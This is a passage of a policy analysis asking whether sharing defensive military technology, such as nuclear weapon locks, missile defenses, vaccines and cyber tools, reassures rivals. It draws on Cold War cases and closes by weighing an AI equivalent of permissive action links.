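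Jervis grants this but thinks the two countries needed tanks for different reasons. France needed them only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because nothing else could break through the French lines. A useful question about ambiguous technology is therefore whether a defender would still want it if nobody else had it, rather than whether a defender could use it. A defender would still want a warning radar, but probably not a heavy gun that destroys fortifications.

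The broader theory that the balance of offense and defense helps explain war has fared worse. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons. It concluded that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If leaders give the balance little weight when deciding on war, they may also give it little weight when judging technology shared by a rival, although Lieber did not study such sharing.

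Defenders of the theory reply that it doesn't require classifying each weapon as offensive or defensive. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to overcome $1 billion of defenses, the ratio is 3, whether or not both sides have tanks.

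*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) suggests using exercises at an army training center to measure how much attackers must spend to win. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to buy any conventional weapons at market prices. The attacking commander would get more and more money until the attackers won, say, 70% of the time. Lynn-Jones admits that the result might explain little, because skill and politics vary between real armies and states often misunderstand new weapons.

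These replies answer the charge that the balance is meaningless reasonably well, but a receiver needs to know what one particular technology would do in its rival's hands. A version of Lynn-Jones's exercise might help. Suppose the attackers must spend $3 billion to win. If giving the defenders a new radar raises this to $4 billion, and giving it to the attackers instead lowers it only to $2.8 billion, the radar mainly helps defense. The result would hold only for the terrain and forces assumed, and a suspicious government might not accept its rival's figures.

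A receiver also has to worry that a rival may later use a defensive technology offensively. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes the offensive realists' view that aggressors will hide their intentions and then turn existing military technology to offensive ends. On this view, even an accurate judgment about how a rival uses a technology today is of little use if the rival can switch quickly.

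### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the most systematic study of how to tell a technology's uses apart, though it covers civilian and military uses rather than defensive and offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe ask why states manage to limit some technologies by treaty and not others. They point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so calling something dual-use explains very little.

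Their first dimension is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for civilian or military purposes. They judge it by whether the two versions look different, whether developers make them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more information to detect cheating, which usually means better spying or more intrusive inspections.

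Integration is how widely a state uses the technology across its armed forces and its economy. It can be judged by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to learn about much more than what they came to check. Someone inspecting a drone factory for hidden weapons might also discover weak points in other military drones or steal a commercial design. High integration therefore makes inspection more dangerous for the inspected state, even when low distinguishability makes it more necessary.

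Vaynman and Volpe applied a codebook to 24 weapons and weapon platforms, such as warships and rockets. Because some technologies changed over time, this gave them 29 cases:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology. Technology put few obstacles in the way of agreements. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often reached agreements but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
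| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States sometimes reached agreements, by accepting close inspection or by limiting only a narrow set of activities. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, modern biotechnology, space technology from 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

The history of rockets suggests that it matters whether a rival can tell military technology from civilian technology. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles as for its space program, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the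 two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites helped too, but a US intelligence estimate from 1971 attributed the change to differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

By the 1970s, peaceful and offensive space technology were hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that they would not use the Shuttle that way, which may well have been true, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

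Nuclear power shows that states can sometimes accept a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting the plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognized that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. These German expectations are not evidence of what Moscow concluded.

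The study is a limited guide to shared safety tools. Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes from historical records, and the outcomes were treaties, not changes in what one side believed about the other. They also excluded components and support systems that are not weapons in themselves, a category that would include a nuclear lock and many other safety tools.

The biggest gap is that a technology can be easy to distinguish from civilian equipment but very hard to identify as defensive or offensive. They rate air defense, including missile defense, as highly distinguishable because an interceptor battery looks nothing like an airport radar. Israel had no trouble recognizing Egypt's missiles as military in 1973, but it needed to know whether they would protect Egyptian cities or an Egyptian advance.

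Their method is still useful if an observer instead asks whether the defensive and offensive versions look different, whether their makers build them differently, where the owner deploys them, and how long conversion would take. For air defenses, location is probably the best clue, since batteries around a capital are less alarming than mobile ones near the border. Integration carries over more directly, because letting a rival inspect a radar network is risky whatever the rival is trying to find out.

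### Can technology make motives easier to see?

New technology can sometimes make a program's purpose clearer. Volpe had earlier considered how 3D printing might affect nuclear programs. It could help a country build a bomb in secret, because a printer can make many different parts and reveals less about what is being made than specialized tools do. But printers also produce digital records, and manufacturers already build in sensors that collect data remotely. If suppliers and inspectors could use those data to track what a program makes, a country that wanted only electricity could show that its program had no other purpose.

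This works only if a country that wants a bomb can't produce the same reassuring records. This is the separating condition again, but it now depends on how hard the records are to fake rather than on how much a country loses by sharing. Inspectors would also have to interpret the records. Volpe imagines an inspector who finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, which the company says belongs to an experiment unrelated to weapons. His argument is theoretical and concerns a technology that nuclear programs had only begun to adopt, so it shows that transparency is possible rather than likely.

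He also lists ways a country can reassure others about its nuclear program, whatever technology it uses. It can accept monitoring and limit its capacity to make bomb material, depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, or have other states guarantee its promises. Each would hurt a country that secretly wanted a bomb more than one that didn't.

### Biodefense

Biodefense, meaning protection against biological weapons, is a particularly hard case because studying a threat can mean creating it. Scientists who want to test a vaccine have to grow the germ. If they want to know whether the vaccine would work against a more dangerous strain, they may have to make that strain.

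Vaynman and Volpe draw on Gregory Koblentz's finding that researching, developing, producing and testing biological weapons requires virtually the same capabilities as defensive programs and legitimate civilian work. A state can hide a weapons program in a medical institute that does real medical research. Stockpiles and delivery systems have revealed large programs, but most programs were small. Turning a germ into a reliable weapon is still difficult, so a defensive laboratory may give a state a good start on an arsenal but does not amount to one.

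The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing biological weapons but allows work on protection against them, so whether some experiments are legal depends on their purpose. Its negotiators left out verification, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty in ways that other states found hard to detect. Later attempts to add verification failed. By then, biotechnology companies had many trade secrets to protect and opposed inspections. Vaynman and Volpe count the case as only moderate support for their theory, because the theory predicted that there would hardly be a treaty at all.

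Sharing the results of biodefense can mean sharing a vaccine, a modified strain of a germ, or the method for making that strain. A state that gives its rival a vaccine against a germ it secretly plans to use spoils its own weapon, so an aggressor would lose more by sharing that vaccine than a peaceful state would. But the rival doesn't know which germ an aggressor would choose, and an aggressor could give away vaccines against all the others without weakening its weapon. A vaccine could also protect the receiver's troops if the receiver used the germ itself, so a peaceful state might hesitate to share it. Sharing the modified strain or the method for making it would help the receiver test its defenses, but it would also give the receiver much of what it needed for a weapon.

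### Cyber defense

A government that wants warning of cyberattacks may break into a rival's network to see which tools the rival is building and whom it is targeting. The same access could also let the government delete data or shut systems down, so a rival that discovers the intruder may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage until the sabotage begins. Even an intruder that plans only to watch might change its mind in a crisis.

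Cyber tools are just as ambiguous. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weaknesses. Attackers use it to find a way in, and defenders use it to find the same weaknesses first. Security testers also need the latest attack methods, because testing with old ones proves little.

*The Unsettled Question of Offense vs Defense in Cyberwarfare*, a commentary from the EastWest Institute, argues that physical effects, and how they complement military action, determine whether a cyber weapon is offensive or defensive. That may be a sensible rule for assigning blame afterwards, but it doesn't help a government that has just found unfamiliar code in its power grid. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that states manage behavior when they can't limit a technology, and they accept that a response would then come only after the damage. They expect AI to pose the same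 problem.

States have had more success with rules about behavior. The United States opposed Russian proposals at the United Nations for cyber disarmament treaties, but in 2015 it reached a narrow agreement with China intended to reduce industrial espionage. In 2021, UN members agreed on nonbinding norms for state-sponsored cyberattacks, with no provision for verification.

Telling a rival about a flaw in its software is probably better evidence of peaceful intent than giving it a scanner. Once the rival fixes the flaw, the sender can't use it to break in, so a sender that was planning an attack would lose a way to carry it out. But an aggressor that knew of 50 flaws could reveal one and keep 49. A warning can also backfire if it shows how the sender got the information. A government that tells its rival about malicious code on a military server has to explain how it was able to see the server.

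### Three questions about a shared tool

These cases suggest asking what else a tool can do, who would be able to see it being put to that other use, and how fast the change could happen. The answers differ a good deal even among tools that everyone would call defensive:

| Tool | What else can it do? | Who could see that? | How fast could its use change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fortifications | Free troops to attack elsewhere | Anyone with satellites could see the troops move | Days or weeks |
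| Mobile air defenses | Cover an advancing army | Anyone with satellites, if the owner doesn't hide them | Hours or days |
| Vaccine against a known germ | Protect troops who will use that germ | Mostly insiders, unless vaccination is on a large scale | Weeks, if a weapon already exists |
| Network scanner | Find a way into a rival's systems | The target, if it notices | Minutes |

The receiver should ask these questions about the sender's copy of the technology as well as its own, because the sender's possible uses affect how threatened the receiver should feel, and the receiver's possible uses affect how much the sender risks by sharing.

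Speed matters only in comparison with how quickly the other side can react. A receiver can tolerate an ambiguous technology if

time to notice a change + time to respond < time to complete the change

Suppose a rival needs three months to convert a defensive system for attack, and the receiver needs one month to prepare. If the receiver inspects monthly, it would notice the conversion within a month and be ready a month later, with a month to spare. If it inspects every six months, the rival could finish before the receiver noticed. No inspection schedule would be frequent enough for a network scanner, which its owner can point at a new target in minutes.

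## Did sharing nuclear safety devices reassure the other side?

Locks on nuclear weapons are among the most clearly protective military technologies because they can't increase a weapon's range or explosive force. If sharing a defensive device ever reassures a rival, these locks should be a favorable case. The United States shared such technology with Moscow in the early 1960s and again after the Cold War, but withheld it from China and Pakistan.

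### How the locks work

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has pieced together how permissive action links work from unclassified sources. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. A four-digit version followed, so that two people could each hold half the code. Some blocked the space where a crew had to insert a firing component, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Later types did more:

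| Type | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Category A, for missiles | An electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. The crew unlocked it by plugging in a portable device. |
| Category B, for bombs | A similar switch with fewer wires, which a crew could operate from the cockpit. Users could also check the code, change it or relock the weapon. |
| Category D | Six-digit codes. Different codes could unlock different groups of weapons, run a training exercise or disable the weapon. |
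| Category F | Much like Category D, but with a 12-digit code. |

A thief who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Some later locks therefore disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. With only ten tries, the thief would have a one in a thousand chance of guessing a four-digit code.

The harder problem was a thief who bypassed the lock. Engineers had simply attached the first locks to the weapon's electrical circuits, and they realized that someone could fairly easily wire around them. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory started work on a system that would disable the weapon if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it could work. Designers then buried the locks deep inside the weapon, and wrapped some locks or whole weapons in a skin that would wreck the weapon if anyone pierced it.

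A later lock is therefore part of the weapon itself, and engineers who install one have to know how the firing system works and what damage would reliably disable it. One country can explain the idea of a coded switch to another in a few sentences, but it would struggle to help with a later lock without learning about the other country's warheads or revealing something about its own.

Safety devices, which guard against accidents rather than thieves, can also be part of the weapon's design. An environmental sensing device keeps a missile warhead from arming until it has detected the acceleration, free fall and deceleration of a real flight. A "weak link" is a component that fails early in a fire so that the weapon can't detonate, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. The 1961 crash of an American bomber in North Carolina shows why these devices matter a great deal. The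 impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's bombs.

### Four decisions about sharing

Sharing safety devices also protects the sender, but the United States has sometimes refused to do it. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, used archives and 20 interviews to investigate why. Earlier explanations focused on the sender's motives, such as concern that sharing might look like approval of nuclear weapons or reduce the government's support at home. Ding argues that the technology matters too, because complex devices are much harder to share than simple ones.

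Between 1961 and 1963, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about basic safety and security technologies, including permissive action links (PALs). This sharing did not require good relations, since it happened during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Livermore had not yet finished its work on tamper-proof weapons, and the basic idea was simple enough for Soviet engineers to develop without American hardware or visitors.

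In the early 1980s, China asked for the same help with PALs. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request back to the United States after visiting China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason was questionable, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state.

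A decade later, in 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues concluded that China still relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety," meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists told Hecker they were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security, but the State Department limited cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguards, which are measures for tracking nuclear material. Many officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea.

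The program got as far as a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to protect and account for nuclear material. It collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. By then China may not have needed American locks. The Los Alamos group had guessed in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with locks.

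Ding's Pakistan case runs from 1998, when the country tested nuclear weapons, to 2003. The United States withheld complex devices, including PALs, but helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the aid included training, helicopters and night-vision goggles, and that American officials had debated sharing PALs but decided that the law forbade it. The legal objection was stronger than in China's case because the treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew thought the refusals were a mistake and told the two reporters, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

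Ding's fourth case is the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the United States and Russia signed in December 1994 to let their weapons engineers exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. They had already begun working together under the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress set up in 1991 to help the collapsing Soviet Union transport, store and dismantle its weapons safely. In an account from the Stanley Center (2023), an American official who worked on that program recalls that the first warhead security project with Russia's defense ministry cost $3 million and that annual spending later passed $50 million.

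In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), American and Russian participants describe what they shared, including crash-resistant containers, railway cars and equipment for emergency teams. The two sides also tested each other's systems for monitoring warheads in storage. In 2000 Livermore specialists explained how to use a solvent to remove high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts, and Russian specialists said that the United States had "given us a gift." But the Russians also believed that the U.S. energy secretary had promised them fast computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and this was a sore point for years.

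### Trust came before sharing

Ding attributes the difference between Russia and China to the tacit knowledge that engineers must pass on when they share complex devices. People gain this know-how through practice and can't fully write it down. A manual may describe how to remove old explosive from a warhead, but an engineer who has done it can also say what usually goes wrong. To share this knowledge without revealing secrets, engineers have to talk at length, judge which questions are safe to answer, and believe that the other side isn't just trying to extract information. This takes established contact between the two groups, so some trust has to exist before a country can share a complex device.

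In 1988 Soviet and American scientists measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites. The Soviets feared that American instruments would pick up secret information from electromagnetic interference in the cables, but at first they couldn't explain the worry without revealing something sensitive. The scientists eventually agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't need. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading scientist at one of Russia's weapons institutes, said that both sides came away with some trust in each other and that this shaped all their later work.

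The two sides still took years to reach the most sensitive subjects. In December 1992, Rady Ilkaev, another Russian weapons scientist, raised the problem of taking warheads apart safely, but the first formal workshop on it took place in June 2000. John Ruminer of Los Alamos, who led the American delegation, says in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *John Ruminer Interview* that both governments were at first reluctant to let weapons engineers discuss warhead safety. In his view, years of exchanges on science and the safety of materials built the trust that made the workshop possible.

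Hecker wanted to follow a similar sequence with China, beginning with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and moving to weapon safety later. Washington's close supervision prevented this, and his laboratory lost the ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

This history also makes it hard to separate Ding's explanation from a political one. China's engineers lacked close contact with the Americans partly because officials in Washington opposed it. Russia also differed from China in ways that had little to do with engineers. The Soviet collapse had badly frightened Washington about the security of Russian weapons, and according to Ilkaev, approval from both countries' top leaders removed most bureaucratic obstacles. Ding's theory is plausible, but three cases of complex technology, only one of them successful, can't show how much of the difference in outcomes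 it explains.

If Ding is right, however, sharing a complex device is a poor test of whether sharing creates trust, because most receivers of such devices already trust the sender to some degree. Finding that Russian engineers thought well of their American partners in 2000 doesn't show that the technology changed their minds, because they might not have received it if they had thought badly of the Americans.

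### Why help can look hostile

According to Sanger and Broad, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off. This early fear of a backdoor was reasonable. Category D locks accept codes that disable the weapon, and one of Bellovin's sources suggests that some locks allow this from a distance. An American engineer would consider this a safety feature, but a Pakistani general would have to trust that no American had a copy of the code.

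The history of the locks would not have calmed him, since the United States had wanted them partly to keep control of weapons stationed with its allies. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for other countries' forces.

Pakistan could have built a simple lock from an American description, but Ding thinks a complex lock requires know-how, and a description would leave out much of it. A receiver therefore has the most reason to fear a backdoor in the devices it is least able to copy itself.

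In Ding's account, China feared that the Americans would use cooperation to gather intelligence. Hecker's history gives plenty of grounds for this fear. Agnew collected rock samples at the Chinese test site, with his hosts' permission, and Los Alamos analyzed them to learn how the ground there would carry seismic waves. That would help the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests from far away. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew this and let them in anyway, so they evidently thought the visit was worth the risk. Hecker values the exchanges partly because they gave the United States one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons program.

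Some of the intelligence risk comes from the safety work itself, even when both sides act in good faith. A container for the core of a Russian warhead has to fit the core and handle the heat it gives off, so American designers had to discuss the size and heat of Russian cores, which a spy would also have wanted to know. The American participants remember these as delicate subjects.

Generosity did not remove suspicion either. Lev Ryabev, a former Soviet minister who became Russia's first deputy minister of atomic energy, thought that both countries had to benefit, and that if only one did, "there would be suspicion." Olga Vorontsova, of the Russian institute VNIIEF, recalled that the imbalance in what the two sides paid hung over the relationship "like the sword of Damocles." This complicates the theory of costly signals, because a country that can't see why its rival would make a sacrifice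 may assume that the rival is secretly gaining something. The rival could avoid this by explaining what it gains from the project, but then the project is weaker evidence of its intent.

The Chinese program was meant partly to build trust, but suspicion damaged it even after it had ended and left each side with a grievance. When Hecker tried to revive it in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who led China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, could get his government to agree that it was legal but not that it was beneficial. Qian's colleague Hu Side said the Cox Report had hurt the two of them personally, because much of the Chinese public now believed that the country's weapons pioneers had relied on stolen designs.

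### Did anyone change their mind about American intentions?

Ding set out to explain why the United States shared or withheld technology, not how the receivers interpreted those decisions. For three of his four cases, there appears to be no public evidence that the receiver came to see the United States as less likely to attack.

No known Soviet document or memoir reports that learning about PALs in the early 1960s changed anyone's view of American plans. Hecker (2023), in *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev*, asked Ryabev what had brought the two countries together on nuclear matters. Ryabev spoke of arms control talks, the global effects of nuclear accidents and the joint tests of 1988, but did not mention PALs. The omission is weak evidence, since he was a young scientist in a closed city in the early 1960s and may never have heard about them then.

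Pakistan reacted with suspicion, as far as is known, and it never received the devices that might have changed its view. China didn't receive them from the United States either, so its case is evidence only about the effect of years of contact and milder kinds of help. Hecker believes the contact and help strengthened relationships between the two countries' defense communities. But he also cites Brad Roberts, who reviewed a series of nuclear dialogues between American and Chinese officials and outside experts. Roberts found that the participants understood each other's terms and doctrines better afterwards, but that the meetings did not significantly reduce strategic mistrust.

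The Americans also learned little about China's plans from this contact. In October 1994 Hecker spent a week with Chinese weapons scientists, who said that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without telling him, China carried out a test. According to a later history by Hui Zhang, the test was meant to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads. The scientists may have been telling the truth, since China announced a major safety improvement after a test in 1996. But their interest in safety was compatible with a program to modernize the arsenal.

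The best evidence comes from Russia, where several participants say their views changed. Ilkaev remembered that "step by step, trust grew stronger and internal suspicions gave way" to a wish to solve problems together. Vorontsova was the most direct, saying that the early contacts between the laboratories had assured her side, to a certain extent, that there was "no threat to the Russian side" and no chance that sensitive information would leak.

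Vorontsova seems to have meant that working with the Americans was safe, not that the United States would never attack. She was also describing contacts from before the warhead agreement, which supports Ding's claim that trust had to come first. Yuri Barmakov, who directed another Russian weapons institute, listed three stereotypes about Americans that he gave up, none of which had much to do with war: that they used only the latest equipment, that money came to them easily, and that they never noticed anyone else's success.

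These witnesses are not a fair sample of Russian opinion. Most were scientists who chose to cooperate and whose institutes needed the money. Many spoke about 20 years later for *Doomed to Cooperate*, a collection Hecker edited, whose contributors overwhelmingly want cooperation to continue. Skeptics' views are harder to find. Vladimir Rogachev of VNIIEF mentioned that some Russian agencies had balked at the warhead agreement, and Roger Hagengruber of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, recalled that Russia's security service took a harder line as companies and former officials tried to profit from the work. He thought the way the program grew had contributed to lasting suspicion in both countries.

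Ryabev was grateful for the American aid and called it considerable, but said that the United States and Russia had each pursued their own benefits. If other Russian officials reasoned as he did, the aid gave them little reason to revise their view of American intentions, since even a hostile United States would have wanted Russian weapons to be secure.

Some parts of the program might have been more informative. From 1996 the two countries also worked together to keep their weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests. A country that hoped to disarm Russia would have had little reason to help it maintain a working arsenal. But American equipment also helped Russia destroy surplus warheads faster, which a suspicious Russian could have taken as the real aim. And Washington refused to hand over the fast computers, which might have helped Russian weapons scientists most. It had good reasons,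 since the same computers could help design new weapons, but the refusal made the whole effort less convincing as a sign of goodwill.

Any trust the scientists built either did not spread to their governments or did not last there. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, writes that each side gained confidence in the safety and security of the other's weapons. He also lists Moscow's continuing complaints, including NATO's expansion and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses. President Putin set out many of these in a speech in Munich in 2007, the year Ding's Russian case ends. After the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting. Relations might have worsened sooner without the exchanges, but nobody has found a way to test that.

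The practical results look much better. Russia had no serious nuclear weapons accident in the years after the Soviet collapse and, by Hecker's account, lost very little nuclear material. Ryabev insists that Russia always had its weapons under control, so this record can't be credited entirely to American aid, but he agrees that Russia learned from the joint work how to improve nuclear safety. In China, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. Hecker believes that cooperation made Chinese weapons sites more secure too, but he lost direct contact with them after 1999 and admits he isn't sure how much they adopted.

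### Is there an equivalent for AI?

The US National Security Commission on AI and Jason Matheny, one of its members, have proposed looking for an AI equivalent of PALs. The appeal is that sharing it would make a rival's systems less likely to cause a disaster without making them more powerful, and the United States could do so even while relations were bad.

The best precedent is the sharing of 1961 to 1963, when the technology was simple and the receiver could build its own version. A comparable AI safety measure might be a rule that an AI system cannot fire a weapon until the weapon receives a code from an authorized commander. A rival could adopt the rule without installing American software, so it would have no backdoor to fear. A measure that works only when engineers build it into a model during training is closer to the later locks. Sharing it would probably require long conversations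 between developers, who might reveal how their best models work.

Ding's argument suggests that governments should share simple measures early and let their engineers get to know each other before sharing complex ones. This is sensible advice, but the process may be too slow for AI. In the Russian case, twelve years passed between the joint nuclear tests and the workshop on dismantling warheads, while AI developers may replace their models several times a year.

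The comparison with a lock is also imperfect. A warhead is a single object that its owner can count and guard, and a thief can't copy it. Someone who steals an AI model can copy it freely and try to remove the lock from one copy without damaging the rest. A PAL also guards only against unauthorized use. A similar lock on an AI model wouldn't stop the model from behaving dangerously while an authorized person is using it, just as a PAL doesn't stop a president from ordering a nuclear attack.

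Someone may well solve these problems and find a suitable device for particular uses of AI. The proposal has a reasonable precedent as a way to prevent accidents, but almost none as a way to convince China that the United States has peaceful intentions, because there is no evidence that the original locks convinced the Soviet Union.

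## Did offers to share missile defenses convince the other side?

In theory, giving a rival a working missile shield should reveal more about the giver's intentions than describing a nuclear lock does. A shield, unlike a lock, could affect who survives a nuclear war, so the giver would be giving up something valuable. Ronald Reagan offered to share a missile shield with the Soviet Union in 1986. Later American governments made smaller offers to Russia and China, such as data exchange or a technical briefing.

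### Why the fear grows as arsenals shrink

Because a missile shield works best against retaliation that a first strike has already weakened, it becomes more threatening as both sides disarm. Suppose each side has 6,000 warheads, and one of them also has 300 interceptors that never miss. The side with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of the other's warheads. Now suppose the same thing happens after both sides have cut their arsenals in half:

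| Warheads before the attack | Survivors | Stopped by the shield | Retaliation that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Real interceptors miss, and submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so no attacker could count on this result. But a government could reasonably refuse to cut its missiles while its rival was building a shield. Sharing the shield would not remove this worry, since shields on both sides would still favor whichever side struck first.

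In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on missile defenses partly based in space. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first, according to Podvig (2013), who reconstructed their response from internal documents. American intelligence applied the same logic to Soviet defenses. It estimated that year that Moscow would have little confidence in them against a full American attack, but would value them against a retaliatory attack weakened by a Soviet first strike.

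### Reagan's offer

Reagan took the Soviet fear seriously. Notes by his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, record that on June 6, 1986, Reagan asked his advisers to think of anything they could offer to show that the United States did not want a first-strike capability. Six days later he gave them a plan, which is in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Both sides would continue their research and invite each other to watch any tests. Neither would deploy missile defenses until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and a side whose system worked would share it.

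Reagan made the offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in a letter that July and repeated it when they met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12. According to the American notes of the first afternoon, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan said that the United States had neither the ability nor the wish to strike first and hide behind a shield. He proposed a treaty that would eliminate ballistic missiles and commit the United States to share the benefits of its defenses. As evidence of American restraint, he recalled that the United States had offered to put nuclear weapons under international control when it was the only country that had them, and Gorbachev then moved on to his next question.

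At the end of the session, Gorbachev said he could not take seriously the offer to share. He said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment or milk factories, so handing over its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution." Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what was in the project.

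Reagan tried another argument the next morning. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for October 12, he said the United States would share the results of its research "out of our own self-interest," because a technology everyone had would not threaten anyone. This gave Gorbachev a reason to think Reagan might keep his word, but it was weak evidence of peaceful intent. It also did not address Gorbachev's demand for a limit on the program.

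That limit concerned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only a small ground-based defense. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise not to leave the treaty for ten years and to keep SDI research inside the laboratory while they destroyed their nuclear weapons. Reagan accepted the ten-year promise but refused to confine research to the laboratory. In the Soviet record of the last meeting, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Gorbachev says that Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space while the Soviet Union disarmed. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to the laboratory limit. Neither man mentioned sharing again in that meeting, and the summit ended without an agreement.

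The two governments' records of the Reykjavik talks are fairly reliable. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) compared them and found differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions. It also reports that Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told American officials during the overnight talks that their plan to continue SDI during disarmament required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it. The offer to share missile defenses was supposed to create trust, but the Soviets would have had to trust the United States already for it to work.

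Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted. The American government would then have had to keep Reagan's promise to share missile defenses, probably against fierce opposition from its own military, and Moscow would have learned whether the promise was reliable. But to accept Reagan's terms, Gorbachev would have had to let SDI go ahead outside the laboratory, and he would not have learned whether the Americans would share the technology until they had developed it.

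### Studies but no plan

Reagan probably meant what he said. The State Department historian James Graham Wilson (2025) writes in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* that he was once a skeptic, but 20 years of studying the records convinced him that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev had to judge what the American government would do, and it had no plan for sharing SDI.

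The Reagan administration did study how to share missile defenses. Memos released as the CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986) show that in May 1986 the agency's director was looking for someone to join a White House study on "how to go about sharing SDI." One of his officials advised sending a person with enough political savvy to look after the director's interests. Another study considered a proposal by Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, for joint American and Soviet control of defenses in space. In July, national security adviser John Poindexter told Reagan that this was unsuitable because the Soviets might secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*).

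Poindexter also sent Reagan a list of criteria for any future scheme. The scheme had to show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority, comply with American policy on technology transfer, protect intelligence sources, and leave the Soviets no way to get around the defenses. These requirements were hard to reconcile. Gorbachev's remark about milk factories was a complaint about American restrictions on technology, and under the study any sharing had to comply with those restrictions. Officials also had not settled what "sharing" meant. The options ranged from exchanging research results to handing over the technology of the system itself.

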